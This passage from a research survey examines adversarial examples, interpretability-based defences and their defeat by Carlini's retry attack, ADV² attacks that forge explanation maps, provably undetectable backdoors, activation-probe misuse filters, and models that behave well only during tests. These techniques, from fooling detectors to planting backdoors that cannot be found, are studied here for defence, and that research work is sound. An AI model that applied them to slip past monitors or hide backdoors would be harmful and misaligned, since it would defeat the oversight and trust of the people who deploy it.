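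20 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.3,

and the filter detects a beach. Without the overlap, the attacker could only raise "beach" itself by 0.15, and nothing would happen.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in a small artificial network, but it leaves open how much this explains in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They passed 100 features through 20 neurons and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. More superposition made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

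Gorton and Lewis could not run the first half of that experiment on a real network, because nobody knows how to set its level of superposition. Instead, they used ResNet-18 image classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct a layer's values from a few active features out of a long list. Its errors were smaller on the more robust classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, object that other differences between the classifiers could have reduced the errors. They also cite work by Bereska and colleagues in which another estimate of the number of features sometimes rose as robustness improved.

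Stevinson and colleagues made the most precise predictions. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. They can therefore recompute the correct answer after an attack and be sure that the network is wrong. The network first compresses the input with a matrix Wₑ and then reads each class c along a direction w_c. The most effective small change for turning class j into class k points along

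Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

PGD found nearly this direction without being given it, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random directions score about 0). Attacks transferred to another network 5 per cent of the time when the inputs were independent, and 98 per cent of the time when strong correlations in the data forced both networks into the same arrangement. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Compression caused the vulnerability in this task, since each piece of evidence correctly counts towards its class.

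The evidence is weaker on real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, overlap between the class directions correlated at 0.89 with an attack's side effects on uninvolved classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. But robustness was low at every width, as Shi and colleagues note, so overlap between the final classes can't be the main reason the wider networks fail. Superposition in earlier layers might be the main reason, but these correlations don't measure it.

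Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

The last two theories may describe parts of one process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used toy models in which some features were fragile by design. Adversarial training made the models drop exactly those features, which left fewer to fit into the same space.

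### Why a cause is not a guarantee

An explanation of adversarial examples identifies one way in which an attack can succeed. A guarantee has to exclude all of them, including any that nobody has thought of. The smallest change that fools a model is

min(d₁, d₂, d₃, …),

where each d is the smallest change that works by one particular cause. Suppose an attacker can fool the photo filter with a change of 1/255 through a bug, 3/255 through a fragile feature and 5/255 through interference. Fixing the bug only raises the minimum to 3/255. Fixing the fragile feature as well raises it to 5/255, provided that no fourth cause works below that, which the three explanations can't establish.

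Robustness proofs don't depend on what causes adversarial examples. Interval bounds hold whether an attack would exploit a bug or a feature, and randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions on noisy inputs. For the same reason, a certificate is a poor explanation of a decision. Engineers who learn that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel can alter an image filter's decision still don't know which part of the image led to it.

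### The case for joining the two programmes

Some researchers think that security research and explaining mechanisms depend on each other, partly because robust models seem easier to interpret. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2025) adapted five robust image classifiers and one ordinary one to detect fractures in X-rays. Under a PGD attack with ε = 4/255, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 93.48 per cent to zero, while the best robust model kept 86.96 per cent. For the robust models, maps of the pixels that influenced each decision more closely matched the areas a specialist had marked. However, the ordinary model was also less accurate on unaltered X-rays, which may explain some of the difference, and the maps don't show how the model used those pixels to reach its decision.

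Elimadi's language task allows a closer comparison. Starting from the same copy of GPT-2 Small, Elimadi trained one model normally and another against attacks on the numbers that represent each word. Both chose the right name more than 99 per cent of the time. The robust model had 1,196 active features at the relevant words, 26 per cent fewer than the ordinary model's 1,612. Its circuits were smaller only when the account had to be very faithful:

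| Faithfulness required | Connections needed, ordinary model | Connections needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the true numbers may be somewhat lower. The advantage at 90 and 95 per cent also appeared in the other robust models that passed the entry tests, and with different training text. However, the robust model did worse on a second task that involved comparing years. The attacks used in training also changed the model's internal numbers for words instead of the words themselves, so a user could not type them.

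Ilyas and colleagues offer a deeper reason to combine the two fields. If an ordinary network relies on patterns that people can't perceive, an explanation based on recognizable features, such as ears and tails, will leave out part of what the network uses. People might not understand an explanation that includes those patterns. An explanation that is both faithful and understandable may therefore require changing how the network is trained, for example with adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis expect the goals of the two fields to align closely if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples.

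Attacks can also test explanations. A researcher who claims to know how the filter recognises a beach should be able to design a picture that it mistakes for one. If the picture works on the first try, that is better evidence than a plausible account of what a neuron does. Attacks that people can describe in words can help researchers find explanations too. If adding a striped umbrella reliably gets prohibited pictures through, the interpretability team has a good idea of where to look.

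The argument for examining a model's internals is strongest for behaviour that rarely appears. Ordinary testing seldom reveals a backdoor, but the weights that implement it are always present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) don't consider behavioural methods such as red-teaming robust against models that might deceive testers by behaving well only during tests. This is a reason to examine a model's internals even when every attack has failed.

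These are good reasons for the two teams at the photo service to share what they find, but they still need different standards of proof. If the interpretability team reports that twenty features overlap with "beach", the security team can build an attack that raises all twenty. If the attack works, the service has found a weakness it might otherwise have missed, but if it fails, the filter could still be vulnerable to an attack unrelated to beaches.

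## Security claims that rely on a model's internals

A defender who knows which internal values a model relies on can watch those values for signs of an attack. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a defence of this kind for VGG-Face, a widely used face recognition network. They hypothesised that the network recognises an ordinary photo by features that people also see, such as the eyes and nose, but mislabels an altered photo because of neurons that correspond to nothing a person would notice.

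Their method, AmI, has three steps:

1. Find the neurons tied to each eye, the nose and the mouth. For the nose, software pastes other people's noses into a photo and notes which neurons change a lot. It then pastes the original nose into other people's photos and notes which neurons hardly change. Neurons on both lists count as "witnesses" for the nose.
2. Make a second copy of the network that amplifies the witnesses and dampens other neurons that are unusually active.
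3. Run each new photo through both copies, and reject it if they name different people.

AmI caught 94 per cent of altered photos on average across seven kinds of attack and wrongly rejected 9.91 per cent of unaltered ones. An earlier detector caught 55 per cent and wrongly rejected 23.3 per cent.

The explanation had some independent support, since on photos from the network's own dataset, the witnesses alone were enough to tell whether a feature was present at least 93.5 per cent of the time. But it is less clear that the explanation accounts for why the method caught attacks. Against two versions of an attack that adds a patch to the photo, amplifying the witnesses caught only 8 and 19 per cent of altered photos, while dampening the other neurons caught 94 and 97 per cent. The dampening step also cropped and stretched some of the network's internal values, which might disrupt a finely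 tuned attack regardless of what the neurons represented.

### The re-evaluation

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI, a defense proposed by Tao and colleagues, is not robust. Tao and colleagues had not stated a threat model, so Carlini asked them for one. They gave an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual size.

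Carlini's attack did not take the defence into account when altering a photo. It picked a wrong person at random, altered the photo until the original network classified it as that person with high confidence, and then checked whether the second copy gave the same answer. If not, it tried again with another person. It succeeded on every photo, with a median of 25 attempts.

This is compatible with a high detection rate. If each attempt independently had a 2.7 per cent chance of fooling both copies, about half of all photos would need no more than 25 attempts:

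1 − 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.5.

A detector can therefore catch 97 per cent of attempts and still fail every time against an attacker who can keep trying on a private copy. Carlini's attack did not let the attacker choose which identity the network would assign, so the result does not cover an attacker who needs to pass as a particular person.

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) replied that Carlini had tested AmI with an unfavourable value of β, the setting that controls how strongly AmI amplifies the witnesses. That value, 60, was the one Tao and colleagues had published. A later version of the reply, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), reports that with β at 60, AmI caught 19 and 40 per cent of the patch attacks, instead of the 97 and 98 per cent originally reported. With β at 8 the figures matched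 exactly, but other attacks needed values between 12 and 19, so the owner would have to know which attack was coming to choose the right value.

Lowering β from 60 to 5 let AmI catch the three altered photos it had missed, which Ma and Ye report as a detection rate of 100 per cent. Their table shows that, at the lower setting, AmI also rejected 4,948 (92 per cent) of the 5,385 altered photos that the network had still labelled correctly. Ma and Ye recommend that future tests count false alarms. They also found that even the operating system affected AmI's results.

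### Fooling a model and its explanation together

Other systems show the explanation to a person. Suppose the photo service's moderators see a map of the pixels that mattered most to each decision. An ordinary PGD attack often produces a strange map, so a moderator might notice the attack.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, designed an attack called ADV² that controls both. The attacker picks a wrong label and a map m, which can be the map of the unaltered picture, and solves

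minimise loss(f(x + δ), wrong label) + λ‖g(x + δ) − m‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here g produces the map, and λ sets how much the map matters compared with the label. The attacker knows both the classifier and the method used to explain it. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, ADV² got the chosen label at least 96 per cent of the time against each of four kinds of explanation. PGD, which did not have to control the map, succeeded only slightly more often. The important areas on the forged maps also overlapped well with those on the original maps.

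Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to the fact that an explanation map describes only part of what the classifier does, so an attacker can change the label without changing the map. They suggest using several types of explanation at once, because pictures forged to fool one type rarely fooled another. An attacker who knows all the types in use could add a term for each to the formula, though this would make the search harder.

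Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, sort attacks on explanations by what the attacker wants to change:

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-preserving | Changes | Stays the same |
| Prediction-preserving | Stays the same | Changes |
| Dual | Changes | Changes |

The attacker may alter the input, the model or the whole system. A lender that controls the whole system could make decisions with a biased model and show customers explanations from a fair one. An attacker who controls the model can plant a backdoor that inverts the explanation map whenever a trigger appears, which is a problem for defences that use such maps to locate triggers.

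Making explanations more stable can help some attackers. If the photo service guarantees that similar pictures always get similar maps, it stops an attacker who wants to change only the map, but it helps one who wants a wrong label with an innocent-looking map. The service could instead require the map to change whenever the label does, but a dual attacker already wants both to change. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that the properties needed against different adversaries can conflict.

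Few guarantees are known for how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly. One applies to networks built from max(0, z), which are exactly linear within small regions. The gradient is constant inside such a region, so an explanation map that consists of the gradient cannot change there. Another uses randomized smoothing to guarantee, with high probability, that the most important pixels before a small change to the input overlap with those after it. Both guarantees cover only certain kinds of explanation.

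### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a backdoor can be impossible to detect in practice, even for someone with full access to the model's weights. The result matters because backdoors seem to be the best case for examining a model's internals.

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. It can then sell applicants a service that changes a few minor details of an application so that the bank approves it.

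A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test T can tell a tampered model from an honest one:

| Pr[ T(honest) = "tampered" ] − Pr[ T(tampered) = "tampered" ] | is negligible.

This is a computational guarantee like those in encryption, except that here it protects the attacker. There are two versions, depending on what the tester can see:

| | Tester can only send queries | Tester sees the weights and training data |
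|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a hidden check to the classifier | The random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, as most cryptography requires | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns are hard |
| Can others reuse the backdoor after seeing it used? | No | Yes |

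The first version uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The company adds a signature check to the classifier and hides a valid signature in the small details of an application. When the check succeeds, it overrides the classifier's normal decision. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone who reads the weights.

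The second version hides the backdoor even from that person, but only in much simpler networks. One of them uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The model outputs the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where training sets only the weights wᵢ. An honest company draws each gᵢ from a bell curve. The dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but depends on a secret key k, so that gᵢ · k is always close to a whole number plus ½. Adding k to an input then reverses every term, because

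cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz).

An application's score changes from −0.8 to about +0.8. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers use as a basis for modern encryption.

The result also limits robustness certificates for these networks. Suppose a correct, efficient verifier could often prove that honest models resist changes as small as k. It could not prove this for a tampered model, because the claim would be false. Running the verifier would therefore distinguish honest models from tampered ones, which the theorem rules out. Any correct, efficient verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest models too, even if they are perfectly robust.

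### How far the result reaches

The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who has the weights does not cover modern networks, which train all their layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs a known random distribution of honest weights for comparison, which a pretrained model doesn't have. It also notes that the 2022 paper included no tests on real architectures. Other researchers have used program obfuscation to extend the theory to language models, but this approach is still far too inefficient to use.

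Newer work is closer to practice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the lattice-based version with ordinary numerical software, and its statistical tests found no difference between honest and tampered models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors in modern image classifiers that withstood the defences tested, but acknowledges that it has no full proof of undetectability against a tester who sees the weights. Such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

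Another objection is that the backdoor may give an attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the 2022 lattice-based version, outsiders can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples without the key. The same attack should work on an honestly trained model, because otherwise its success would reveal which model had the backdoor. The bank's main problem would then be that this type of model is easy to fool, whoever trained it.

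Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage in networks with many layers. The tampered and honest distributions differ so little that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester tell them apart. However, the first layer must again be random and fixed, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The effect is also different, because this backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. A company could use the backdoor to prove that it trained a model.

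Whether careful examination of an ordinary deep network's weights can always find a backdoor remains an open question. An auditor who finds none can report which methods they used, but cannot conclude that the model has no backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 paper also discusses a defense in which the bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. This prevents tampering with the random numbers, but it adds a lot of computation. It also works only if the bank knows which procedure to specify, and a bank that hires a company for its expertise usually doesn't know this.

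Further training is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network so that it gives the same answers but its weights never change under gradient descent. The bank could also average the model's outputs over noisy copies of each application, much as in randomized smoothing. This neutralises changes to an application that are much smaller than the noise, but a company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that responds to larger changes.

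A more ambitious proposal comes from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Take a program P that adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face with n hours, and suppose it gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y safely, pick a random number u and compute

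P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) ).

The u cancels, so the answer is x + y if all three calculations are correct, which happens 0.85³ ≈ 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had sabotaged the program on one particular sum would gain little, because the user no longer asks for that sum directly.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this idea to models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial, or certain simple logical rules such as shallow decision trees. The owner can check everything they assume about the model, and their method only needs to query it. Ordinary smoothing is weaker against a malicious trainer, who can corrupt the answers for every input near a chosen one. Their method instead queries the model on inputs that each look like a random example from the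 population, where a model with good average accuracy must usually be right.

These methods depend on having a simple formula for the task. A bank's lending policy might be close to linear, but nobody has a simple formula for whether a photograph shows something prohibited. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real systems.

### Activation probes as misuse filters

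A more practical use of a model's internals is already common. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal values, or activations, of a model as it processes a conversation. The simplest kind computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations for one token. The developer learns w and b from conversations labelled harmful or harmless, and flags a conversation if its score is too high.

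Probes add little computation because the model has already computed h. If h contains 8,000 numbers, the probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 100 billion multiplications, so the probe adds less than a millionth to the model's computation. A separate language model with one billion weights would add about 1 per cent.

Developers usually combine probes with larger classifiers. If a probe reads every conversation and sends the most suspicious 5 per cent to a larger classifier, the larger one uses a twentieth of the computation it would need to read them all. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses probes and this kind of two-stage screening. It needed about one-fortieth of the computation of the company's single large classifier and refused 0.05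 per cent of real traffic, equivalent to 5,000 refusals in ten million conversations. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful conversations got through, which the company investigated separately with more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

Google uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probe designs, trained on short conversations, did poorly on long ones. New designs and more varied training data helped, and pairing a probe with a language model improved accuracy with little extra compute.

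A probe needs only a direction w that tends to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones, not an explanation of how the model works. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers must consider carefully what follows from finding information inside a network. Like every other filter, a probe must be tested against attackers who know about it and adapt to it.

### Proofs that use an explanation

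An explanation can also help prove something about a model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. Suppose the list has four numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove how accurate the model is would be to run it on every possible list, which means

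64⁴ = 16,777,216 runs.

These transformers have one layer, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight to the output. Someone who understands this can do less work by proving each step separately. The first step requires comparing only 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers. If the larger number always gets enough extra weight, that result covers a vast number of lists.

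A mistaken explanation can't make such a proof false. If the model doesn't give larger numbers enough weight, the check fails and the proof guarantees a lower accuracy. The length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees therefore measure how good the explanation is. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 transformers and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

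The method scales poorly. Even in these tiny models, the weights contain small irregularities that no explanation accounts for. The proof has to assume that they all combine in the worst possible way, so the guarantee gets weaker as they accumulate. Language models have far more layers and no task as easy to define as finding the largest number.

The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. A model proven to be right on 99 per cent of the lists may still be wrong on about 168,000 of them, and an attacker could submit any of those.

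The photo service faces the same choice when its interpretability team reports that the filter recognises prohibited pictures by a certain set of features. The service could turn that report into a security claim by stating that an uploader with 50 attempts and no access to the weights can get at most one prohibited picture in 100 past a probe that reads those features. Attackers can try to refute that claim, and the service can correct it if they succeed. An explanation adds to security only when it leads to a claim with a stated threat model, and that claim is proved or withstands a serious attempt to break it.
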